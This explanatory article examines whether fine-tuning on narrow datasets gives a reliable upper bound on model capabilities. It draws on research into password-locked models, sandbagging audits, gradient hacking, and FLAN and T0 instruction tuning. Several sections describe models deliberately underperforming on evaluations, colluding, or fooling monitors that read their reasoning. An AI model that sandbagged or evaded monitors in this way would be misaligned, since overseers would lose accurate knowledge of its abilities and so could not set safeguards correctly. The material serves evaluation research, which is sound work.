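# When Fine-Tuning on a Narrow Dataset Underestimates What a Model Can Do

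## How fine-tuning is used to find out what a model can do

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a chosen set of examples. Developers mostly use it to turn a general model into a better assistant or programmer. People who test models for dangerous abilities also use it to find out how well a model could do a task when ordinary requests bring out only mediocre work. This is a form of capability elicitation, which is any procedure meant to make a model perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several such procedures, including careful prompts, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, and agent scaffolds (software that runs a model in a loop and guides it through a task). Unlike fine-tuning, these methods don't change the model itself.

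Some researchers argue that no prompt could get a higher score from a model than fine-tuning does. This argument depends on the training examples. Good examples are expensive, and evaluators often have them for only some of the tasks they care about. Training on those tasks may bring out the model's ability on them without bringing out its ability on the others.

### Pretraining, prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning

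A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The network picks up grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming to the extent that they help with prediction. Nobody specifies these skills in advance, so the developer has no list of what the model can do.

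A prompt is the text that a user or evaluator gives the finished model. It doesn't change the model's weights, but the quality of the answer can depend a good deal on the prompt's wording, its layout, and whether it includes a few worked examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers. It adjusts the model's weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the demonstrated answer. The quality of the demonstrations limits how well this works. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that human demonstrations are an inadequate training signal wherever the model could do better than the humans who wrote them.

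Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations, only a way of scoring answers. The model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used a simple version called expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems, and the researchers then trained it on the best 64 answers. The weakness of RL is exploration, because training has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good answer.

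### Why a plain prompt can understate ability

Refusals are the simplest reason a test score can understate what a model can do. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols. The model scored 48.44% before OpenAI adjusted for refusals and 63.46% after. The adjustment counts every refusal as a success, according to a passage of the card quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, so the higher figure is deliberately cautious and the model's real ability probably lies between the two. Both scores are above the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as a warning mark, so the refusals didn't change the verdict. But the same 15-point adjustment would have moved a model that scored 30% from below the mark to above it.

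Developers can get around refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained to carry out even dangerous requests. Other causes of underperformance are harder to spot. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a 2022 finding by Ethan Perez and others that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A model might also sandbag, which means performing below its ability in an evaluation, either on purpose or because someone trained it to. Sometimes nobody has found the right technique yet. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, in some cases long after release. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

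Greenblatt and colleagues offer a vocabulary for describing capabilities, which they call informal because they know of no rigorous account. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt. A prompt that in effect supplies the capability does not count as reasonable. In their example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. A possessed capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompts would elicit it, so the same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor and familiar to the company that built the model.

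A model's prompt-reachable capability is the performance it would show under some reasonable prompt, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. The definition does not settle whether to count performance on a prompt with twenty worked examples, which may partly draw out an ability the model already has and partly supply a new one. It also excludes abilities that a model would show only after further training, which matter once outsiders can train the model themselves.

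Greenblatt and colleagues observe that it is difficult to show by prompting that a model does *not* have a capability, since a hard-to-find prompt might still do better. A single working prompt proves that the model has the capability, but proving its absence would require every reasonable prompt to fail, and an evaluator can try only a finite number. An evaluator who has tried ten thousand prompts without success has grounds for suspecting that the capability is missing, but has not shown it.

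### What depends on a low score

This matters because companies act on low scores. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that Google DeepMind would typically use dangerous capability evaluations to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capabilities, "and so no mitigations are required". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, may conclude that a model lacks a capability and recommend no further action if the model's scores on automated tests stay below preset thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise pairs capability thresholds with heightened mitigations, such as classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and access controls for trusted users.

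A developer has to do more after a high score than after a low one. After OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach its "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, it encrypted the model's stored weights, monitored all of the model's tool use inside the company, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. If an evaluation underestimates a model's ability, the developer may skip such measures when they are needed and release the model with fewer safeguards than it should have.

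The companies know that their tests can miss things. The OpenAI framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures have to go beyond the capabilities that tests have demonstrated, with no certainty about how far beyond. Testing by prompt gives a low estimate of what a model can do, which is a problem because deciding that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an estimate that errs on the high side. Much of the appeal of fine-tuning is that it might supply such an estimate, because it does not depend on somebody finding the right words.

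Evaluators also use fine-tuning more directly, to imitate an attacker. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so OpenAI's framework gives fine-tuning as an example of how to tailor the tests when a release will include the weights. When users will only be able to prompt the model, evaluators fine-tune it as a substitute for prompts that nobody has found. It is in this use that the breadth of the training examples causes trouble.

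The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation, and lists fine-tuning as one possible measure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute compared what eight developers had reported about particular models. It found no mention of elicitation for five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts and similar methods. The closest methods to fine-tuning were Anthropic's use of helpful-only variants and OpenAI's "custom post-training", though OpenAI did not specify which evaluations had received it. Judging by what companies publish, they seem to train models on the dangerous task itself less often than the frameworks might suggest.

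### Training sets, test sets and task families

Redwood Research calls this last practice capability-specific fine-tuning. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on one set of tasks, the training set, and then measures its performance on another, the test set. The training set can also be called the elicitation set, because its purpose here is to bring out a capability. The two sets must not share questions, or a high score might reflect memorization. The test set is meant to represent the evaluated distribution, which is the full range of tasks the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about.

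How the evaluator splits the tasks between training and testing matters a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 100 in each of ten subjects. If the evaluator randomly assigns half to the training set and half to the test set, about 50 questions from every subject end up in training. Both sets then come from the same distribution, so fine-tuning on the training set is on-distribution training. Anything that holds the model back in one subject will almost certainly show up during training, which can then act on it.

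The evaluator could instead keep each subject whole, putting five subjects in the training set and five in the test set. A task family is a group of tasks that share a subject or format and that stay together when someone divides the data. Splitting by family leaves the five test subjects out of training, so a good score on them is evidence that the effect of training carries over to new kinds of task. If the score is bad, the model may lack the ability, or the training may have failed to bring it out.

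Random sampling does not remove the ambiguity when there are only a few tasks to sample. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks, including collusion and evading a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The developer randomly assigns five tasks to training and five to testing, so each task has an even chance of going untrained. If collusion lands in the test set and the model does poorly on it, the developer cannot safely conclude that the model is unable to collude, because it might be sandbagging on that task, which it was not trained on.

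Evaluators fine-tune on narrow datasets partly because they lack broader ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that high-quality demonstrations may exist for only a limited part of the range on which one wants to measure capabilities. Evaluators can also choose a narrow dataset deliberately, because training on the task being tested may teach the model a skill it did not have, and the test would then measure what the model learned from that training. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that behaves harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, which even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do. Keeping training and test tasks separate guards against this problem, but it means the training data doesn't cover some of the tested tasks.

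The test set may itself be narrower than the range of real-world tasks, a concern that *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* raises about proxy tasks in general. This problem would remain even if the elicitation set covered the test set perfectly.

### Recovery share and transfer gap

An invented example illustrates two quantities that help in comparing experiments on this question. A researcher has hidden part of a model's ability behind a secret string of characters, as experimenters do with password-locked models. On a broad mix of science questions, the model scores 20% by default and 60% when the prompt includes the string. The researcher fine-tunes one copy on biology questions alone and another on questions from the whole mix, then tests both on the whole mix without the string.

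| Condition (invented figures) | Score | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 20% | 0% |
| After training on the narrow set | 30% | 25% |
| After on-distribution training | 58% | 95% |
| Unlocked with the string | 60% | 100% |

The recovery share is the part of the known hidden gap that an elicitation method closes:

recovery share = (score after elicitation − default score) ÷ (unlocked score − default score)

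The hidden gap is 40 points. Narrow training closes 10 points of that gap (25%), and on-distribution training closes 38 (95%). The transfer gap is the score after on-distribution training minus the score after narrow training, which here is 58 − 30 = 28 points.

Recovery share is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing the model's ceiling, which is 60% in this example but unknown for an ordinary model. An evaluator with only the biology questions would see the score rise from 20% to 30% and might reasonably conclude that 30% is the model's limit. If the threshold for extra safeguards were 50%, the evaluator would judge the model safe even though it can score 60%.

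The transfer gap can be measured on any model without a secret string, given examples from the whole range of tasks. It can understate or overstate the hidden ability. If on-distribution training in the example had also failed, reaching only 32%, the gap would be 2 points even though most of the ability was still hidden. If that training had taught the model new material and raised its score to 70%, the gap would be 40 points, including 10 beyond what the string could unlock.

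## The argument that fine-tuning bounds what prompts can reach

The argument for treating a fine-tuned model's score as a ceiling on prompting is that fine-tuning can change the model in more ways and is a better search method. A prompt changes only the model's input, while fine-tuning changes its weights. Fine-tuning can therefore make the model behave as if a good prompt were always present, and it can also make changes that no prompt could. Someone who tries out prompts learns only how well each one scored, whereas each training example yields a gradient, which shows how to adjust every weight to make the demonstrated answer more likely.

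The argument has three premises:

1. If a prompt can get the model to perform at some level on a set of tasks, some setting of the weights can get it to perform at least as well without the prompt.
2. Fine-tuning finds such a setting.
3. The training examples represent the tasks that the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about.

If all three premises hold, the model scores at least as high after fine-tuning as it would with any prompt, including ones nobody has thought of. The third premise is easy to overlook because defenders of the argument tend to build it into their description of the test.

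### What a prompt cannot change

Theory supports the first premise fairly well. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) give an example simple enough to work through by hand. They trained small neural networks to predict coin flips. Each sequence came from a coin whose chance of landing heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the networks learned to estimate a coin's bias from the flips so far. A prompt in this setting is a run of invented flips placed before the real ones.

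The networks then had to predict a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After *h* heads and *t* tails, an ideal predictor gives each possible bias *p* a weight proportional to *p*^*h* × (1 − *p*)^*t*. This expression has at most one peak, at *h*/(*h* + *t*). The new task requires two peaks, which no run of flips can produce, so no prompt can prepare the predictor for it. In the experiments, none of the prompting methods reached the best possible predictions, even when the prompt consisted of optimized numerical vectors instead of flips. Retraining all of the weights did reach them.

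*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) contains a related theorem about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For a particular pretrained transformer, adjusting some of the weights is enough to memorize any dataset of a certain form, but adding optimized prompt vectors is not, however many one adds. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that ordinary text prompts of practical length cannot make a transformer with fixed weights solve every task. They also proved that finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An evaluator therefore probably cannot measure the best-prompt score directly.

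These results show that prompts have limits that weight changes can overcome. They don't show that training will produce the right weights, which is the second premise and largely an empirical matter. In the coin experiments, the researchers trained the networks on 256,000 sequences from the same pair of coins used in testing. Few evaluators of dangerous capabilities have nearly as much training data that matches what they test. Genewein and colleagues also caution that large language models sometimes generalize less well from what they learn in training than from what they read in a prompt.

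### Hubinger's and Carlsmith's versions

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, applies the argument to models that might try to fail a test. He treats a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it tried. Prompting alone doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model that recognizes the test can give whatever answers it likes. Training the model on good answers first should remove its tendency to give bad ones.

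Hubinger's example is a set of multiple-choice questions about developing biological weapons. The evaluator splits the questions at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. Hubinger thinks tests of this kind will probably remain trustworthy until models are well into the superhuman range. The main exception he allows is a model that deliberately interferes with its own training, which he expects to be very difficult. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports this expectation, reporting that even models specially trained to resist fine-tuning lose their resistance within several hundred steps. He has less confidence in reinforcement learning, because it requires the model to produce some successful attempts on its own.

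Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* recommends the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's writing on the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis for another perspective. The hypothesis is that if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can nearly always get the model to do it. This applies to more tasks than Hubinger's claim, since people can check many tasks that they couldn't demonstrate, but Carlsmith is less sure of it. One reason to believe it is that the model already has the ability, so training only has to bring it out. However, a model might never make a successful attempt at a task that nobody knows how to demonstrate. The hypothesis also allows for rare exceptions, so an evaluator who sees a model fail can't use that failure to bound the model's ability without knowing that the task isn't one of them.

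Both versions involve training on the task in question. Hubinger specifies "the exact same task" and requires the training and test examples to be independent draws from the same source. Carlsmith's hypothesis is about training a model on a task to get it to do that task. Neither version implies that a model trained on biology questions will show its full ability in chemistry.

### The two parts of a shortfall

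An evaluator who wants an upper bound should worry about the shortfall, which is the best-prompt score minus the score after fine-tuning, both measured on the evaluated tasks. When the training examples were narrow, the shortfall has two parts:

shortfall = (best-prompt score − score after on-distribution training) + transfer gap

In the invented science example from the previous section, if the secret string is the best prompt, the model scores 60% with it, 58% after on-distribution training and 30% after training on biology alone. Training on biology alone therefore falls 30 points short of the best prompt. On-distribution training would still miss 2 of those points, and the other 28 are the transfer gap.

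The bounding argument gives a reason to expect the first part to be close to zero or negative, but not to expect a small transfer gap. An evaluator could accept everything Hubinger says about on-distribution training and still underestimate this model by 30 points after training it on biology.

The first part is negative when on-distribution training raises the score above what any prompt can reach. If that training had raised the score to 70%, the first part would be −10 points and the transfer gap 40 points, but the shortfall would still be 30 points. The score after narrow training is an upper bound on what prompts can reach only if the transfer gap is no larger than the margin by which on-distribution training beats the best prompt.

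*Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* states that training on demonstrations is guaranteed to bring out a model's ability up to the level of the demonstrations or the level at which the model can imitate them, whichever is lower. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on the games of chess grandmasters. If the model still plays worse than a grandmaster, it was probably below that level before the training. If it now plays like a grandmaster, it may have been capable of better play before the training. Imitating people can also be the wrong approach for a model. Josh Clymer, in the Redwood Research post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to work as a person does might make it perform worse.

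In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) calculate the transfer gap when nothing carries over from one kind of task to another. They assume that the tasks fall into separate groups, each with its own rule to learn. If training covers a group that makes up a fraction π of the test and improves the score on that group by Δ, the average score over the whole test improves by π × Δ. Training on every group would have improved the average by Δ, so the transfer gap is (1 − π) × Δ. With ten subjects of equal size and 40 points to gain in each, training on one subject raises the overall score by 4 points and leaves a gap of 36.

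Donoway and colleagues measure improvement in prediction error instead of test scores, but the arithmetic is the same. Real subjects overlap, so the true gap will often be smaller than this.

### Clymer's coverage claims and the ten tasks

Clymer makes coverage an explicit part of the argument. A developer who relies on fine-tuning has to defend two claims. The first is that if the model underperforms on the test set, it also underperforms on the training set. The second is that training removes the underperformance on the training set, so none remains on the test set. For the second claim to hold, underperforming must raise the model's loss or lower its reward, and training must remove the behaviour in response.

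The first claim is easiest to support when both sets are large random samples from the same pool, because whatever causes the underperformance will then probably appear in both sets or in neither. The sample size needed depends on how many kinds of task there are. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting coupons. If there are *n* equally common kinds of example, it takes an average of *n* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) random draws to see every kind at least once, which is about 29 draws for 10 kinds and about 519 for 100.

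Clymer's earlier example splits ten tasks at random into two sets of five. Suppose the model underperforms only on collusion. Half of the possible splits leave collusion out of training, and in those cases training cannot correct the underperformance.

In the other half of the splits, the training set includes collusion, but the test set doesn't. To learn how well the model can collude, the developer would have to hold out some collusion examples for testing. Repeating the experiment with the two sets swapped doesn't help, because each run still tests the model only on tasks it wasn't trained on.

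The odds improve if the model underperforms on several tasks for the same reason and training on any one of them corrects them all:

| Tasks on which the model underperforms | Chance that training includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

But if training has to correct each task separately, half of the affected tasks go uncorrected on average, however many there are. A random split therefore protects fairly well against a general tendency to underperform, but poorly against a problem with one task.

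Clymer points out that training is likely to correct a model that sandbags on many tasks, and that odd results may expose one that sandbags on only a few. But a result looks odd only to someone who knows roughly what to expect. Clymer gives the example of a model manipulating its own internal activity to fool a monitor. Nobody knows how good a model should be at that, so a low score wouldn't raise suspicion. Unintended underperformance is hard to notice for the same reason.

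### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Training on examples of every task would eliminate the transfer gap, but it may also teach the model the skill that the evaluator is trying to measure. Training on tasks very different from the test tasks reduces this risk but widens the gap.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, encountered the problem in an experiment with two teams. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform on certain tests, and the other team had to identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the underperforming models' full ability on that task, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. Even with training allowed, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

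On-distribution training removed nearly all of the shortfall in these models. Taylor and colleagues recommend it as the best way to remove possible sandbagging for now, though they warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to correct than models that do so for reasons of their own. The honest models show that a score can also rise when there is no sandbagging to remove. Training may have brought out an ability that ordinary prompts had missed, or it may have taught the model something new.

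Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose classifying training by what the model could already produce in a realistic number of attempts. Training counts as elicitation if it makes those answers more common, and as creation if it lets the model produce answers it previously couldn't in that many attempts.

The size of the improvement doesn't show whether training added a new ability or drew out one the model already had. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by *e* raised to the power of the reward advantage of a right answer over a wrong one, divided by β. If a model gets a problem right once in 1,000 attempts and the advantage is 10β, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 22:1, and the success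 rate from 0.1% to 96%. Yet a few thousand attempts by the original model would probably have produced a correct answer. Trying the original model many times is therefore a useful check, although it can't show that an answer is out of reach under every prompt.

Researchers have also tried to distinguish elicitation from teaching by how much information the training has to supply. If the model already has the ability, training may only need to show it which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". One example is enough to show which kind of answer the task requires, but teaching a model to add would take many more.

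Their measure, excess description length, starts from the model's loss on each training example before the model learns from it. The loss is higher the less probable the model considered the correct answer, and bits are a unit for it. For *n* examples:

excess description length = total of these losses − *n* × (average loss of the finished model on test examples)

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits and end with a test loss of 1 bit after four examples. The first model's losses on the four examples are 3, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 6 bits. Four examples at the final test loss would add up to 4 bits, so the model's excess description length is 6 − 4 = 2 bits. The second model's losses are 3, 3, 2 and 2, so its excess description length is 10 − 4 = 6 bits. Both models improved by the same amount, but the first did so after one example, which suggests it already had the ability.

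Experiments are consistent with this argument. Donoway and colleagues report that after they taught models a skill such as multiplication, learning a task that used it took 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching does to reach comparable performance, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to reading comprehension. In many cases, a single example elicited much of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many weights training may change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

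The boundary is less sharp than these figures might suggest. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compare prompts, training data and weight changes on a common scale. They look for the shortest computer program that gets a model to a given score, counting any prompt, data or weights in the program. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. But models fresh from pretraining often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and further general training by the developer cut this by several orders of magnitude. It can therefore take a lot of information to bring out an ability that a model already has. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no cut-off because they see no principled way to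 choose one.

If such measures become reliable, evaluators will have less reason to keep training and test tasks apart. They could train on the evaluated tasks and then estimate how much of the gain came from teaching. They would still need examples of those tasks, because excess description length compares training losses with losses on test examples from the same distribution. An evaluator who has only biology questions can use it to study the model's ability in biology, but not to find out what the model is holding back in chemistry.

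### Whether a small correction spreads

A defender of narrow training can reasonably reply that underperformance may be easy to remove because it is much simpler than the skills it hides. Clymer notes that developers need very few training examples to stop a model from refusing requests, and that "do not sandbag" is a similarly simple rule. If a model holds back because of a single line of reasoning, training on a handful of tasks could remove that reasoning, and the model would then do its best on every task. Clymer extends the idea to underperformance in general. If the test differs only slightly from the real-world situation in which the model would perform well, little information separates the two, so a small change to the weights might be enough to make the model perform well in both.

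The work on elicitation makes the first half of this reply plausible, since a small amount of information often unlocks a lot of ability. But those experiments generally trained and tested models on the same kind of task, so they don't show that the improvement spreads to other kinds.

Whether the effect of fine-tuning spreads to other tasks depends on what the training changes. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes a global decision about whether to underperform at all from a local decision about whether to underperform on a particular type of input. Training on chess might remove the global tendency, or it might only give the model a habit of answering chess questions properly, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The model's results on a chess test would be the same in both cases.

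For the correction to reach an untrained task, the underperformance there must share a cause with underperformance that appears in training, and the training must change that cause. Even then, several things could go wrong:

- The evaluator may have too few demonstrations. Clymer is not certain that a handful would be enough.
- The underperformance may be too rare in the training set to matter. If a model does badly on one task in a hundred, correcting it has only a small effect on the average loss, and training may leave it alone.
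- The model may respond differently to training examples than to the test. A demonstration consists of text that somebody else wrote, while in the test the model continues its own text. Models may be able to tell the difference, and one that can might do well only when imitating others. Clymer mentions a remedy, which is to mix human passages into the model's own answers at irregular points.

The last of these problems can also occur with on-distribution training, so the two sets can still differ in other ways even when their subjects match.

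Evaluators sometimes have to depend on this kind of spread. Taylor and colleagues observe that for open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to produce good example answers to train on. Demonstrations written by one model may also disrupt another model's reasoning style. Reinforcement learning is an alternative if someone can judge the results. If nobody can, the evaluator has to train on other tasks and hope that the effect carries over. It did not carry over for one of Taylor and colleagues' models, which underperformed only on certain tasks.

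## Instruction tuning tested on kinds of task left out of training

In 2021, two research groups measured on a large scale whether fine-tuning improves a model on kinds of task left out of training. Language models of the time often did badly on plain requests, and both groups wanted to make them better at following instructions in general, not to find dangerous abilities. To check that the improvement was general, they withheld whole task families from training.

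In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion weights that had only been pretrained, on dozens of tasks phrased as instructions. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting model FLAN.

### Withholding a whole cluster

The procedure had five steps:

1. Collect 62 public datasets and sort them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarization, or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).
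2. Write ten templates for each dataset that turn its examples into instructions. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review is positive.
3. Set one cluster aside.
4. Fine-tune the model on the other clusters, using at most 30,000 examples from each dataset.
5. Test the model on the cluster set aside, then start again from LaMDA-PT with a different cluster withheld.

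Each cluster's score therefore comes from a separate copy of the model, which had no training on any dataset of that type.

This split by task family is a much harder test than withholding single examples, because a model trained on other translation questions learns the format, the usual answer length and the quirks of the dataset. Withholding an entire dataset removes only some of this help. Bosma and Wei (2021) point out in *Introducing FLAN* that training on one question-answering dataset might improve results on another. When the whole family is withheld, training can help only through what different kinds of task have in common.

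The difficulty of the test depends on how the researchers group the tasks. When Wei and colleagues tested natural language inference, they also left paraphrase datasets out of training because the two kinds of task are so similar. They acknowledge that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) withheld four kinds of task at once from a single model, T0, which has 11 billion weights. They grouped datasets mainly by format because grouping by skill proved too vague. Datasets said to test common sense, for example, ranged from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. Two groups with different formats can therefore require the same skill, so a withheld group may be less new to the model than it looks.

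### More kinds of training task, better results on the withheld ones

FLAN and T0 both improved on tasks withheld from training. Bosma and Wei report that FLAN beat ordinary prompting without worked examples on 21 of 25 datasets. T0 matched or exceeded GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets.

To find out how much breadth contributed, Wei and colleagues withheld three clusters (natural language inference, commonsense reasoning, and factual questions that the model must answer from memory) and varied how many others they trained on. Wei and colleagues report these averages on the withheld clusters:

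| Clusters in training | Datasets in training | Average score on withheld clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 49.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 55.0% |
| 3 | 26 | 59.3% |
| 4 | 30 | 59.2% |
| 5 | 34 | 60.8% |
| 6 | 37 | 61.9% |
| 7 | 39 | 63.5% |

An evaluator who had only the first cluster, summarization, would have measured 49.9% and missed at least 13.6 points that broader training brings out. The score was still rising when the last cluster was added, so 63.5% may not be the limit. The fourth cluster, sentiment analysis, added nothing, so some kinds of task help much less than others. The experiment can't show which help most, because Wei and colleagues added the clusters in only one order, starting with those that had the most datasets.

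Training on four datasets from each of the same seven clusters, instead of one, also helped, improving the withheld scores by almost 10% on average. Adding more templates for the same datasets made little difference. For T0, however, more prompts per dataset raised scores on most withheld datasets, which Sanh and colleagues suggest may be because their prompts varied more in length and style. They also increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. The median score rose each time on all five withheld datasets they compared, but the results didn't consistently become less sensitive to prompt wording.

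Much of what carried over to the withheld tasks seems to have been the habit of following instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on inputs and outputs without instructions, it averaged 37.3 on four withheld clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. All the tasks in their collection require the model to work out what the user wants, so training on some of them can correct a weakness that affects the rest. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of the seven datasets where instructions were largely redundant, such as those that ask the model to finish a sentence.

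### Smaller models got worse on withheld tasks

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of five sizes. Every model improved by a large margin on the tasks included in training. The models with 68 billion and 137 billion weights also improved on 13 withheld tasks, but those with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million did worse on them than before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

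After fine-tuning, the smaller models scored lower on the withheld tasks than their untuned versions did with an ordinary prompt, so their fine-tuned scores were not an upper bound on what they could do. An evaluator who looked only at the training tasks would have seen a large improvement and had no reason to suspect this.

The model size at which instruction tuning starts to help on withheld tasks isn't fixed. Sanh and colleagues found gains with a model of only 3 billion weights. They suggest that their results may differ from FLAN's because of their model's design and pretraining, and because their prompts were more varied. Size may therefore have been only part of the problem in the FLAN experiment.

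Fine-tuning can still erode abilities that it doesn't train. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned recent open models on four datasets, each from a single business task. After about two passes through the data, further training didn't improve the models' work on the task, while their general ability to follow instructions declined.

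### An average gain is not a ceiling

The 2021 experiments tested whether training on other tasks helps, and it usually did. But comparisons in the FLAN results show that prompting sometimes produced higher scores than this training. In the table below, "with examples" means the prompt included several worked examples of the task. The FLAN scores are averages over different wordings of the instruction.

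| Withheld test | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (natural language inference) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 27.2 |
| English to Romanian translation | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 20.5 |

The translation scores use BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Instruction tuning raised the Romanian score from 3.5 to 16.7, but the untuned model scored 22.9 when its prompt included five worked translations. Five sentence pairs can't teach a model Romanian, so the untuned model must already have had the ability, and an evaluator who saw only the tuned model's score might well have underestimated it. FLAN, the tuned model, still scored lower when it was given worked examples too. On Natural Questions, FLAN scored higher than the original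 model once it had examples, but its score without them was below what prompting could get from the original model.

Another experiment by Wei and colleagues gives a rough idea of the transfer gap. They took FLAN models that had not been trained on a given cluster and optimized a short prompt of numerical vectors on a task from that cluster. On RTE, the optimized prompts reached 83.0% with 32 training examples and 91.7% with the full training set, which is 13 points above FLAN's average without an optimized prompt. On CommitmentBank, another inference test, that average was 64.1%, and the optimized prompts reached 87.5% with 32 examples and 98.2% with the full set. CommitmentBank's scores are imprecise because the test has only 56 questions. The full training sets may also have taught the models something new, though 32 examples are less likely to have done so.

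The wording of a prompt also continued to matter after fine-tuning on dozens of datasets, so Sanh and colleagues still had to search for a good prompt. T0 had a median score of 33.65% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage. When they removed the instructions from the prompts, the median rose to 57.93%.

### Varying the number of tasks at a fixed budget

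In the 2021 experiments, adding kinds of task also added datasets, so the models had more distinct examples as well as more variety. Later researchers separated the two by keeping the amount of training constant, and variety has generally still helped.

*Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) provides the clearest early result, from a toy problem. It describes small models trained on a million examples of replacing one string with another, where each replacement rule counted as an instruction. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples of each training rule. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always succeeded. *Only-IF* (2024) reports the same pattern with the same number of training examples. There is no reason to expect the figure of 400 to apply to real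 tasks, but the experiments show that a model trained on a large dataset can fail completely on unseen tasks if the dataset contains too few kinds of task.

Experiments with larger language models show more gradual gains. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights on 20,000 programming problems. One run used problems of a single type, and another used four types. The model trained on four types did better on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain.

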